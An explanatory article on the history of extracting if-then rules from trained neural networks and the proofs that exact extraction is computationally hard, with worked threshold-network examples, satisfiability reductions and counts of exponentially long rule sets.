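# Computational limits and scaling failure in extracting rules from neural networks

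## What rule extraction was meant to do

Rule extraction means producing if-then rules that describe what a trained neural network does. Researchers worked on it from the late 1980s through the 1990s, when neural networks were often accurate on practical problems but it was hard to tell why they gave a particular answer. A doctor can check a rule such as "if the ECG is abnormal and cholesterol is over 200, predict heart disease", but can't check a table of several hundred connection weights in the same way.

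### The networks and the people who used them

Most of this work concerned feedforward networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple processing units, from input units through hidden units to output units that give the decision. Each input unit holds the value of one feature of the case, with 1 for true and 0 for false if the feature is yes/no. Every connection between units has a positive or negative weight. Each hidden or output unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and then adds a constant called the threshold term (or bias). A threshold unit outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise.

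Practical networks mostly used a smooth version of that step, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which climbs from near 0 to near 1 as the total t rises through zero. The usual training method, backpropagation, needs this smoothness because it calculates how the error on a set of examples with known answers would change if each weight moved slightly. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so everything the network learns is stored in them.

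In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Craven (1996) wrote that a typical network has hundreds or thousands of numerical parameters. He saw two other difficulties. Hidden units combine several inputs, so the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others. A concept that an expert would recognise is often spread over many hidden units, each of which also helps represent other concepts.

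By 1993, people commonly complained that neural networks were black boxes. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) compared a trained network to Fermat's remark about his last theorem, which announced a wonderful discovery without revealing it. They wanted to repair expert knowledge, so they turned a specialist's incomplete rules into a network, trained it on examples, and aimed to extract the corrected rules. Craven lists a wider range of motives. A hospital might want to inspect a diagnostic system before trusting it, and a scientist might learn from the rules that some neglected feature matters. Other users needed only an explanation of one decision at a time.

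Some of the pressure to extract rules came from expert systems, a rival technology that reasoned from explicitly stated rules and could show users the chain of rules behind a conclusion. In *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, Diederich (2008) looked back at the motives set out in the field's first major survey, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Explanation to users came first. The survey also covered safety-critical work, such as air traffic control, power plants and surgery, where an engineer might compare the extracted rules with a specification. Diederich thought this comparison would get about halfway to verifying the software.

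The plan was to train a network first and then translate it into rules, even though other programs could already learn rules or decision trees directly from data. Craven argued that networks predicted new cases better on some problems, and that few rule learners could represent what some tasks, such as predicting sequences, required.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that this plan conflated two aims. One is to produce a readable and accurate model of something such as a disease, and for this it helps if the rules happen to correct one of the network's mistakes. The other is to understand how the network itself works, which requires rules that repeat the mistake. If the network gets even one test case wrong, the rules cannot match both the network and the truth on that case. Any claim about the limits of rule extraction has to distinguish these aims, because only understanding the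 network requires exact agreement with it.

### Rules, exactness and fidelity

With yes/no inputs, the smallest part of a rule is a literal, which is a condition on one input, either "x is true" or "x is false". A conjunctive rule fires when all its literals hold, and each condition in its "if" part is called an antecedent. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) joins several conjunctive rules with "or" and predicts the class if any of them fires. An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of its N conditions hold, so a conjunctive rule is the special case in which M equals N.

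Exact extraction produces rules that agree with the network on every possible input. Fidelity, a looser measure, is the share of tested inputs on which the rules and the network agree.

Craven's thesis has a small example that shows all of these at work. The network has no hidden units, only five yes/no inputs feeding one threshold unit. The weights on x1 to x5 are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the threshold term is −9. The output is 1 when

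6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9 > 0.

Craven extracts three rules for an output of 1:

- x1 and x2 and x3
- x1 and x2 and not x5
- x1 and x3 and not x5

Take the middle rule. With x1 and x2 true and x5 false, the total is 6 + 4 + 0 − 9 = 1, already above zero. The rule leaves x3 and x4 free. Since x3 adds 0 or 4 and x4 adds nothing, the total is either 1 or 5, and the output is 1 whatever the free inputs are. So the rule is valid. (The thesis puts the most that x3 and x4 can add at 6, which is a slip. The figure is 4 in the retelling by Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*.)

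Now drop a literal and let the newly free input take its worst value. Without "not x5", x5 may be true and x3 false, and the total falls to 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3. Without x2, both x2 and x3 may be false, which leaves 6 − 9 = −3. Without x1 the total can fall to 4 − 9 = −5. Each shortened rule fails on at least one input, so no literal is superfluous. A valid rule with this property is a prime implicant. The same arithmetic covers all three rules:

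| Rule | Lowest and highest total | Lowest total once a literal is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 and x3 | 1 and 5 | −5 without x1; −3 without x2; −3 without x3 |
| x1 and x2 and not x5 | 1 and 5 | −5 without x1; −3 without x2; −3 without "not x5" |
| x1 and x3 and not x5 | 1 and 5 | −5 without x1; −3 without x3; −3 without "not x5" |

No other prime implicants exist. If x1 is false, the total can reach only 4 + 4 − 9 = −1, so every valid rule must contain x1. If x1 is true, the total is −7 plus 4 for each of the conditions "x2", "x3" and "not x5" that holds, so at least two must hold for the total to exceed zero. A shorter description of the same network is therefore "x1, and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}". Each of the three conjunctive rules combines x1 with a different pair of these conditions.

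Five yes/no inputs have 32 possible settings, and the output is 1 on eight of them. The three rules joined by "or" are right on all 32, so this is exact extraction. Without the last rule, the other two are wrong on the two settings where x1 and x3 are true and x2 and x5 are false, so fidelity over all settings falls to 30 out of 32, or about 94%. Measured fidelity would still be 100% if neither of those settings appeared in the test sample. A high fidelity score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks when there are many inputs and the sample is small.

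In larger networks the output is usually a graded number, and the user applies a cut-off, say 0.5, or picks the class whose output unit has the highest value. Extracted rules describe the network together with this decision procedure. Craven noted that when the inputs and output classes are discrete, a finite set of rules can always describe the network exactly, because there are finitely many possible inputs. The open questions were how much computation it would take to find such a set and how long the set would be.

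Researchers can extract rules from a network with hidden units either one unit at a time or from the network as a whole. A unit-by-unit method treats each hidden and output unit as a small network like the one above, writes rules for it, and combines the results. In another of Craven's illustrations, the output is on if any of three hidden units is on. The first hidden unit is on when x1 and x2 are true, the second when x2, x3 and x4 are true, and the third when x5 is true, so the combined rule is "(x1 and x2) or (x2 and x3 and x4) or x5". This method assumes that hidden units are nearly always fully on or fully off. Towell and Shavlik thought the assumption mild, but Craven objected that trained hidden units often take intermediate values. A whole-network method looks for rules that run directly from inputs to outputs. It applies to more kinds of network but usually takes more computation.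 The literature calls unit-by-unit methods "local" or "decompositional" and whole-network methods "global", or "pedagogical" when they treat the network as a black box.

### What "hard" means here

A network with five binary inputs has only 32 possible input settings, so a person can check them all. Each added input doubles that number, which is exponential growth. Thirty inputs give over a billion settings. At a billion settings a second, a computer would need about 36 years to check every setting of sixty inputs, and some 40 trillion years for a hundred. Under polynomial growth, the work increases as a fixed power of the problem's size. If it increases as the square, for example, doubling the number of inputs quadruples the work. Computer scientists generally treat polynomial algorithms as the feasible ones, and they usually measure the work for the worst case, meaning the hardest problem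 of a given size.

NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a given list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every one. Either this problem and tens of thousands of others all have fast algorithms, or none of them does. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP.

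A single input on which the network disagrees with a rule is enough to show that the rule fails, but showing that it holds may require accounting for every input the rule covers. Problems such as this one, whose "no" answers have short proofs, form the class co-NP, and the hardest among them are co-NP-complete. The check was trivial in the five-input example because each free input has one worst value, so it was enough to test the single setting that combines them. This shortcut doesn't work with hidden units, because a value that pushes one hidden unit towards "on" may push another towards "off".

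An NP-hard or co-NP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Hardly anyone in the field expects P = NP, but no proof rules it out. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. He had lowered it slightly, and then partly restored it, after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that a standard NP-hard problem requires fully exponential time. "NP-hard" should therefore not be read as "takes exponential time". A worst-case result also leaves open whether the networks people actually train are among the hard cases.

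### Two senses of scaling

Craven distinguished two things researchers could mean when they said rule extraction did not scale. Running time could grow too quickly with the number of inputs, units and weights, or the extracted rule set could grow too quickly as the input space got larger and the network's behaviour more complicated.

The time needed to extract rules and the length of the resulting rule set are separate problems. A fast program may print ten thousand rules, and a network whose behaviour can be described in one line may still require an enormous search to find that line. Faster computers reduce running time but don't help a person faced with a rule set too long to read. This problem was already known from expert systems. As Diederich pointed out, an explanation drawn from a badly organised rule base with hundreds of conditions per rule is hardly transparent, even though every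 step is explicit. Researchers therefore measured comprehensibility by counting the rules and the antecedents in each, which is crude but allows experiments to be compared.

Craven also observed that methods that write rules for each hidden unit tend to return more rules as the network gets bigger, even if the bigger network computes nothing more complicated. The length of a rule set may therefore depend on the extraction method as well as on the function the network computes.

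### From 1988 to 1999

Zhou traces the field to Gallant's 1988 work on "connectionist expert systems", which used a neural network as the knowledge base. According to Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (1994), Gallant's medical system explained a conclusion by adding the inputs that supported it to the "if" part of a rule, in descending order of weight, until their combined weight exceeded that of all the inputs left out. Doctors judged the resulting rules "reasonable". Also in 1988, Saito and Nakano published one of the first methods that searched systematically through combinations of literals. They already had to cap the number of literals in a rule to keep the search manageable.

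Fu's search over the connections into each unit followed in 1991. Two years later, Towell and Shavlik compared their M-of-N method with SUBSET, their own version of such a search. Thrun published a whole-network method for testing rules in 1995. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes Trepan, the central algorithm of Craven's thesis. Instead of searching for rules, Trepan uses a network's outputs on chosen queries to grow a decision tree that approximates the network.

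The survey by Andrews and colleagues appeared in December 1995. Two workshops on rule extraction followed in 1996, and at one of them Golea presented a proof that the task is NP-hard in many cases. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) surveyed the field again in *Truth will come to light* and found that most techniques were still designed to extract rules from feedforward networks. Craven and Shavlik (1999) wrote in *Rule Extraction* that after nearly a decade of active research the technology had not made the impact it should have.

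Researchers still expected the need for rule extraction to grow, but work on it faded during the following decade. The computational limits may explain the decline, or researchers may have moved on for largely unrelated reasons. A hardness proof cannot show which explanation is right, because it concerns the worst case. Showing that the limits caused the decline would require evidence that researchers ran into them on the networks they cared about and stopped for that reason.

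## Proofs that exact rules are hard to check and to find

Exact extraction depends on being able to tell whether a candidate rule is valid. For a single threshold unit this is easy: as in Craven's five-input example, set each free input to its worst value and see whether the total stays above zero. For a rule that fixes the inputs in a set S at values vᵢ and predicts an output of 1, the test is

b + Σ(i in S) wᵢ·vᵢ + Σ(i not in S) min(0, wᵢ) > 0,

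where wᵢ is the weight on input i and b is the threshold term. A unit with 100 inputs needs about 100 additions, even though a rule with ten literals covers 2^90 input settings.

Finding the shortest valid rule that covers a given case is also easy for one unit. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, rank the case's features by how much each contributes to the total, then keep features from the top until the rule is valid. A feature contributes its weight if it is true and minus its weight if it is false. In Craven's five-input unit, take the case where x1, x2 and x3 are true and x4 and x5 are false. The contributions are 6, 4, 4, 0 and 4. The total can fall to −7 if only x1 is fixed and to −3 if x1 and x2 are fixed, but it cannot fall below 1 if x3 is fixed as well. So the shortest rule for this case has three literals.

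### A network that encodes a formula

This shortcut fails when a network has hidden units. To prove that rule checking is then hard, theorists use a reduction, which turns any instance of a known hard problem into a rule-checking problem. A fast rule checker would therefore solve the known hard problem quickly too.

The known hard problem here is satisfiability. An instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins a few literals with "or", and the question is whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Satisfiability is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, one that is both in NP and NP-hard. Take this small formula:

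(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)

The recipe for turning it into a network of threshold units has three steps.

1. Create one input unit for each variable.
2. Create one hidden unit for each clause. Give it a weight of 1 from each variable that appears plainly in the clause, −1 from each variable that appears with "not", and 0 from the rest. Set its threshold term to the number of "not"s minus 0.5. The total is then the number of true literals minus 0.5, so the unit is on exactly when at least one literal in its clause is true.
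3. Create an output unit with a weight of 1 from every hidden unit and a threshold term of 0.5 minus the number of clauses. It is on only when all the hidden units are on.

For the formula above, the totals are:

- h1: x + y − 0.5
- h2: −x + y + 0.5
- h3: −y + z + 0.5
- output: h1 + h2 + h3 − 2.5

The output is 1 exactly when a setting makes the whole formula true. The simplest possible rule, "always predict 0", has an empty "if" part. It is valid for this network only if no setting satisfies the formula. It fails here because the output is 1 whenever y and z are both true.

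Adding a fourth clause, (not y or not z), adds a hidden unit, h4, with the total −y − z + 1.5, and changes the output unit's threshold term to −3.5. The first two clauses can both be true only if y is true. The third then requires z to be true and the fourth requires z to be false, so no setting makes all four clauses true, and "always predict 0" is valid.

| x, y, z | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Output with three clauses | Output with four clauses |
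|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A computer can build such a network quickly for any formula, since it needs only one hidden unit per clause and one output unit. A polynomial-time rule checker would therefore decide satisfiability in polynomial time. And because a single counterexample is enough to refute an invalid rule, the problem belongs to co-NP. Checking a rule is therefore co-NP-complete for Boolean threshold networks, even with one hidden layer and weights of −1, 0 and 1. (Nothing depends on the empty "if" part. Add an input u that the network ignores, and the rule "if u, predict 0" is equally hard to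 check.)

The table also shows why the worst-case sum is too high. Each of the four hidden units is on for some setting, so a calculation that bounds each unit separately gives a maximum output total of 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 and cannot exclude an output of 1. But in every row one hidden unit is off, so the true maximum is −0.5. Methods that pass constraints through a network layer by layer, such as Thrun's validity interval analysis, have to deal with this gap between the calculated and true maximums.

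Barceló and colleagues prove the same co-NP-completeness for networks whose hidden units are ReLUs, which output the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves it for Boolean threshold networks as well, but in a different way. For ordinary if-then rules, Wurm uses the formula as the "if" part and adds a conclusion that is never true. The rule is then valid only if its "if" part can never hold, whatever the network computes. This works because Wurm allows any combination of "and", "or" and "not" in the "if" part. It would not work for a conjunctive rule, because it is easy to check whether a list of literals contradicts itself. The clause-by-clause network gives a more informative result for rule extraction, because its rule is as simple as possible and all the difficulty comes from the network.

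### From checking rules to producing them

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always extract exact DNF rules in time polynomial in the size of the network plus the length of the rule list. The limit includes the length of the list because an exact list can be exponentially long in the size of the network, and printing it would then take exponential time. The result also covers any algorithm that might produce correct rules without checking them.

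Suppose such an algorithm exists and lists the conjunctive rules for an output of 1. Take any formula, build its network as above, and run the algorithm on it. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network never outputs 1, so the correct list is empty, because any conjunctive rule that doesn't contradict itself fires on at least one input. With nothing to print, the algorithm must stop within a time limit that depends only on the size of the network and can be computed in advance from the algorithm's running-time bound. If the formula is satisfiable, the correct list has at least one rule, so the algorithm either prints a rule within the limit or is still running when it expires. Running the algorithm up to the limit would therefore decide satisfiability in polynomial time.

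The correct list for the three-clause network contains only the rule "y and z", and the correct list for the four-clause network is empty. Both lists are short, so the difficulty in this proof comes entirely from the search.

The result does depend on the format of the rules. In the four-clause network, each hidden unit is off in one easily described situation, which gives four rules for an output of 0:

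- not x and not y
- x and not y
- y and not z
- y and z

Adding "otherwise predict 1" makes the description exact, and a program can write it down immediately for any network built this way. But the program can't easily tell whether the "otherwise" line ever applies, which is the satisfiability question again. Listing the rules for 0 doesn't help in general either, because a larger network could compute the formula when an extra input u is true and its negation when u is false. One half of the DNF list for either output is then hard to find.

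M-of-N rules avoid this difficulty more neatly. Each clause unit computes "at least 1 of these literals", and the output unit computes "all 4 of h1 to h4". A unit-by-unit method that keeps the hidden units as intermediate terms can therefore translate the four-clause network exactly into five short rules, almost instantly. The reader still can't tell without further work whether the last rule ever fires. The theorem therefore applies to flat rules, which go directly from inputs to outputs. Rules that refer to hidden units may be quick to extract, but they can leave the hard reasoning to the reader.

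The proof depends just as much on exactness. If a formula with 60 variables has only one satisfying setting, the rule "always predict 0" is wrong on one input out of 2^60, and a test on a million random inputs would almost certainly miss that error. The proof therefore does not rule out methods that only approximate the network, such as the Trepan algorithm of Craven and Shavlik.

### Golea's result and learning rules from data

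Zhou called the result of Golea's 1996 workshop paper, *On the Complexity of Rule Extraction from Neural Networks and Network Querying*, a "salient theoretical discovery" and summarised it as showing that, in many cases, extracting rules from trained networks and extracting them directly from data are both NP-hard. Zhou doesn't specify which networks or kinds of rule these cases cover, so the summary cannot support a claim that every form of extraction is hard. *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* states without qualification that producing rules from multilayer perceptrons (feedforward networks with hidden layers) is NP-hard. Zhou's qualified version is safer, because much depends on the format of the rules and on whether they must be exact.

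Even after Golea's proof, *The truth is in there* (Tickle, Golea and colleagues, 1997) still listed identifying the factors that seem to limit rule extraction as one of the field's key challenges. A 1998 survey by Tickle, Golea and colleagues called for a consistent theoretical basis for what had until recently been a disparate collection of empirical results.

The second half of Zhou's sentence bears on why the field declined. If learning rules directly from the training examples is also NP-hard, then hardness alone is no reason to prefer either that or extracting them from a network.

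*Inducing Interpretable Voting Classifiers without Trading Accuracy for Simplicity* (2011) includes a theorem about decision committees, which are sets of rules that vote on the class. Finding the committee with the fewest rules that fits a given set of examples is NP-hard, even when the true concept is a DNF formula without negations. The paper credits Kearns and colleagues with a similar theorem from 1987 on finding the smallest DNF formula. In both cases, the difficulty lies in finding the smallest rule set. A learner can easily produce some rule set that fits the examples by writing one long rule for each positive example, provided that no two identical examples have different labels.

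Learning rules from data and extracting exact rules from a network both require a hard search, but they differ in how hard it is to check a rule. A program can check a rule against a data set by going through the examples once and looking for an exception, whereas checking the same rule against a network on all possible inputs is co-NP-complete. This difference disappears if the extractor measures fidelity only on a sample, because that check also takes a single pass.

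### Trees, single units and networks compared

Barceló and colleagues tested the common belief that some kinds of model are easier to interpret than others. They took several questions a person might ask about one decision by a model and worked out how hard each is to answer for different kinds of model. The neural networks they studied have ReLU hidden units and yes/no inputs.

| Question | Decision tree | Single threshold unit | Network with hidden layers |
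|---|---|---|---|
| Is this rule for the case valid? | Polynomial | Polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| Does some valid rule with at most k literals cover the case? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| How many of the inputs that fit a partial description get output 1? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

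The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if any other NP question could be answered in a single step. Finding a short rule for a network is at this level because the question has two layers, whether a short rule exists and whether the network gives the same answer for every input that rule covers. Theorists generally believe that #P, the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP, is harder than both NP and Σ₂ᵖ.

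The column for networks is at least as bad as the others in every row, which supports the common belief. But finding the shortest valid rule for a decision tree's output is also NP-complete, even though trees are the standard example of a readable model. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) reports a similar pattern for another kind of explanation, roughly the smallest set of "true" features that keeps a positive answer positive when all other features are false. Finding one is NP-hard for multilayer networks, but also for random forests, boosted trees and decision lists, which are ordered lists of if-then rules. So a model can have an NP-hard explanation problem without being a black box in any ordinary sense.

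Measuring exactly how often a rule agrees with a model over all the inputs it covers requires counting the inputs on which they agree, which is #P-complete even for one threshold unit (see the counting row). A polynomial-time algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the true count for a single unit, but under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for networks with hidden layers. Random sampling still gives a good estimate of a rule's overall fidelity.

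Depth may add to the difficulty. Many of these hardness results hold for a small, fixed number of layers, so they can't separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterised complexity, which treats one part of the problem as small, here the number of features that may change, and measures how the work grows with the rest. Under a standard kind of assumption, and with limits on the number of digits in each weight, they showed that the third question in the table is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. Their analysis looks at the worst case and covers explanations of single decisions, and they don't offer it as the definitive measure of interpretability.

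### Real-valued inputs and whole rule sets

Many practical networks take inputs that are not limited to 0 and 1, such as age or blood pressure. Research on verifying modern networks covers this case. Its basic question, reachability, is whether any input within stated limits leads to an output within stated limits. A rule fails exactly when some input that meets its "if" part leads to an output that contradicts its "then" part, so a program that answers reachability questions can also check rules.

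Katz and colleagues had earlier argued that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the claim was right but the proofs had gaps. One gap came from the real-valued inputs. A satisfiability formula needs variables that are true or false, so the network has to reject an input such as 0.2. Katz and colleagues used a small sub-network that was supposed to produce a value between 0 and a tiny constant ε only for inputs within ε of 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1, however, an input of 0.2 produces exactly 0 and passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with the function

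ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5,

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

They then compressed the construction into one hidden layer. Each variable gets two ReLU units, whose sum is the distance of the input from 0.5. Each clause gets one ReLU unit, which is zero if some literal in the clause is true and positive if all are false. The output adds the variable units and subtracts the clause units. The three-clause formula above takes nine hidden units. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the output can't exceed 1.5, and it reaches 1.5 only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The rule "if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is below 1.5" is therefore valid only if the formula has no solution.

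Reachability remains NP-hard when the network is further restricted so that no unit has more than two nonzero incoming weights. It also remains NP-hard when all the weights and threshold terms come from three values (one negative, zero and one positive). Sälzer and Lange concluded that useful classes of network with polynomial-time reachability are unlikely to exist.

They did find one polynomial case, which is relevant to the small networks of the 1990s. Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive. Once the active units are fixed, the rest of the network is linear, and linear programming can settle the question in polynomial time. A network with k ReLU units has at most 2^k such patterns, so ten hidden units require at most 1,024 linear programs, which is manageable. With a thousand hidden units, the method is impractical. The argument does not carry over directly to yes/no inputs, where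 the linear programs become integer programs and are themselves hard, or to the smooth logistic units that most networks of the period used. Still, it shows that the number of nonlinear units can matter more in practice than whether the general problem is NP-hard.

Wurm shows that checking whether a set of rules is correct for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete for rules about ranges of single inputs, for rules about weighted sums of inputs, for M-of-N rules, and for rules of the form "raising these inputs keeps the answer the same". Wurm also studies two properties of rule sets that don't depend on a particular network. A set is consistent if at least one network could obey all the rules, and exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for each input. Both properties are co-NP-hard to decide for the first three kinds of rule.

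For plain conjunctive rules on yes/no inputs, consistency is easy to check but coverage is hard. Two rules that predict different classes conflict unless one contains a literal and the other its opposite, so a program can check consistency by comparing all the pairs. The four rules for output 0 listed earlier, "not x and not y" and so on, cover all eight settings because the four-clause formula has no solution. Checking whether a longer list of such rules covers every input likewise means deciding whether the corresponding formula has no solution, which is the complement of the satisfiability problem.

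Wurm also proves a limit that doesn't depend on computing time. If a finite set of range, weighted-sum and M-of-N rules is consistent and exhaustive for ReLU networks, the only functions it can uniquely determine are constants. Any other ReLU network has a region where its output slopes. If the region is small enough, each rule's "if" part holds either everywhere in it or nowhere. Wurm then changes the outputs inside the region, using only values the network already produced there. The new network computes a different function but still satisfies every rule. This result applies to networks whose numerical output matters, so it doesn't contradict Craven's observation that a finite rule set can always describe a classifier with discrete inputs.

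After some thirty years of work on extracting rules from neural networks, Wurm reported knowing of no earlier attempt to verify them. Wurm overlooked Thrun's 1995 method, which tested candidate rules against a network, but the report is still a fair sign that people rarely treated an extracted rule as a claim that needed proof.

### Training is hard too

None of these theorems shows that extraction fails in practice. Training a network is also NP-complete in the worst case, but people still train networks.

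Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights lets a network with yes/no inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output unit reproduce a given set of examples. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, extended the theorem to hidden units whose output rises linearly from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. They had only a conjecture for the standard logistic function. Lin and Vitter found that training, like rule checking, becomes abruptly harder when going from one unit to several. Linear programming trains a single threshold unit in polynomial time, but training a chain of two is NP-complete.

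These theorems do not cover every case. DasGupta and colleagues note that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for threshold networks if the number of inputs and the number of hidden units are both fixed. The theorems also do not apply to methods that change the architecture during training, for example by adding units until the examples fit. And they concern perfect fits, which few practitioners need.

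Approximate training is also hard in the worst case. According to *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons*, if no setting of a single threshold unit fits the data perfectly, getting within a constant factor of the lowest possible error is infeasible in the worst case unless RP = NP (RP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with a limited kind of error). Backpropagation was often very slow on data with many inputs, which led Judd to study the complexity of training, but it worked well enough to be useful. The most likely explanation is that real data sets are seldom as difficult as the ones in the proofs.

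The same could be true of extraction. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained on heart-disease records to encode a satisfiability problem, and its hidden units may be much easier to describe than in the worst case. Anyone who argues from NP-hardness that rule extraction will fail has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't imply that neural networks will fail too.

Success in training is easy to confirm by running the examples through the network, even if the weights were found by luck or a rough heuristic. A rule's validity has no comparable check, because if every valid rule had a short proof, NP and co-NP would be the same class, which few theorists believe. Even when a heuristic is excellent at finding counterexamples to bad rules, its failure to find one doesn't prove that a rule is valid, since it may have missed an exception.

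Someone extracting rules also has less freedom than someone training a network. If a network with five hidden units doesn't learn the data, the trainer can try ten, but someone explaining a network already in use has to take it as it is. Retraining it into a simpler form may produce better rules, but those rules will describe a different network. Extracted rules must also be readable to serve their main purpose, however quickly a program produces them, whereas a trained network is useful even if nobody can read its weights.

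How much these differences matter depends on which of Zhou's two aims the user has. A user who wants a readable and accurate model can test the extracted rules on held-out examples, and is then in much the same position as someone training a network. But if the aim is to state exactly what the network does, testing can't replace a proof, and the worst-case results apply in full. Sälzer and Lange observe that all known exact algorithms for reachability scale poorly to large networks, so the problem is also hard in practice for modern networks, which are far larger than those of the 1990s.

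## Why an exact rule set can be exponentially long

The four-clause network had a very short exact rule list for an output of 1, and the only difficulty was finding it. With other networks, a person can easily see what the network computes, but the exact list of conjunctive rules is too long to read or even print. More computing time doesn't help, because the long list is the correct answer.

### A vote among equal inputs

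Even a single threshold unit can produce an exponentially long list of rules. Suppose a unit has n yes/no inputs, with n odd, a weight of 1 on every connection and a threshold term of −n/2. It computes the majority function, outputting 1 when more than half of its inputs are true. With five inputs, three true inputs are enough. The conjunctive rules are "x1 and x2 and x3", "x1 and x2 and x4" and so on, one for each of the ten ways to choose three inputs from five.

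With n inputs, each rule has (n+1)/2 literals, and there are C(n, (n+1)/2) rules, one for each way of choosing that many inputs.

| Inputs | Literals in each rule | Conjunctive rules | Settings with output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| 11 | 6 | 462 | 1,024 |
| 21 | 11 | 352,716 | 1,048,576 |
| 51 | 26 | about 2.5 × 10^14 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |

Adding two inputs nearly quadruples the number of rules. A person reading one rule a second would need four days to read the list for 21 inputs and about eight million years for 51. The rules also save little space. With 11 inputs, 462 rules replace a table of 1,024 rows. In *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks*, Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger give the same count for equal weights to explain why their exact algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

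Minimisation can't shorten the list. When only x1, x2 and x3 are true in the five-input unit, some rule must fire. If that rule didn't require x3, it would still fire after x3 became false, when only two inputs are true and the output is 0. So it must require x3, and for the same reason x1 and x2. The setting where only x1, x2 and x4 are true needs a different rule, because a rule that requires x3 doesn't fire there. Each of the ten settings with exactly three true inputs therefore needs its own rule. By symmetry, listing the rules for an output of 0 instead would take just as many.

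A similar argument covers every threshold unit. Replacing each negatively weighted input with its negation (as with "not x5" in Craven's example) makes all the weights positive. The unit is then monotone, meaning that changing an input from false to true can never switch it off. When only the inputs in a given prime implicant are true, a valid rule that fires can't require any other input to be true. It may require some inputs to be false, but monotonicity makes those conditions superfluous. Dropping them leaves a valid rule built from the prime implicant's own literals, and it must contain all of them because a prime implicant has no superfluous literals. So every prime implicant needs a separate rule, and the shortest DNF is the full list of them.

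Majority is the worst case for a single unit. No prime implicant of a monotone function contains another, and Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that the largest collection of subsets with that property consists of all the subsets of half size.

### How the rule language changes the count

Majority over 51 inputs can be written in one line as an M-of-N rule: "at least 26 of these 51 are true". The exponential length therefore comes from the rule language. The network's weights are already a short, exact description of what it computes, but people usually can't read them.

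Towell and Shavlik give an example with unequal weights. A unit is on when

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10.

Three M-of-N rules describe it exactly:

- at least 2 of {B, C, D, E}
- at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} and at least 2 of {X, Y, Z}
- X and Y and Z

The first line expands into 6 conjunctive rules, the second into 12 and the third into 1, for a total of 19. The same unit can therefore be written as one weighted rule, three M-of-N rules or 19 conjunctive rules. The weighted rule is the shortest but requires arithmetic, while each conjunctive rule is easy to apply on its own.

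An M-of-N concept can also be shortened without counting. In *Generalizing conjunctive and disjunctive rule learning to learning m-of-n concepts*, Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh use the fact that at least m of n conditions hold if m of the first n−1 hold, or if m−1 of them hold and the last one does too. Applying this repeatedly gives a nested formula, which for "2 of 4" has 9 literals, against 12 in the DNF. Written out in full, the nested formula for "26 of 51" is only 13 times shorter than the DNF. If each repeated part is named and written once, 676 one-line definitions are enough. That is short enough to print, but a reader has to follow the definitions through up to 51 levels.

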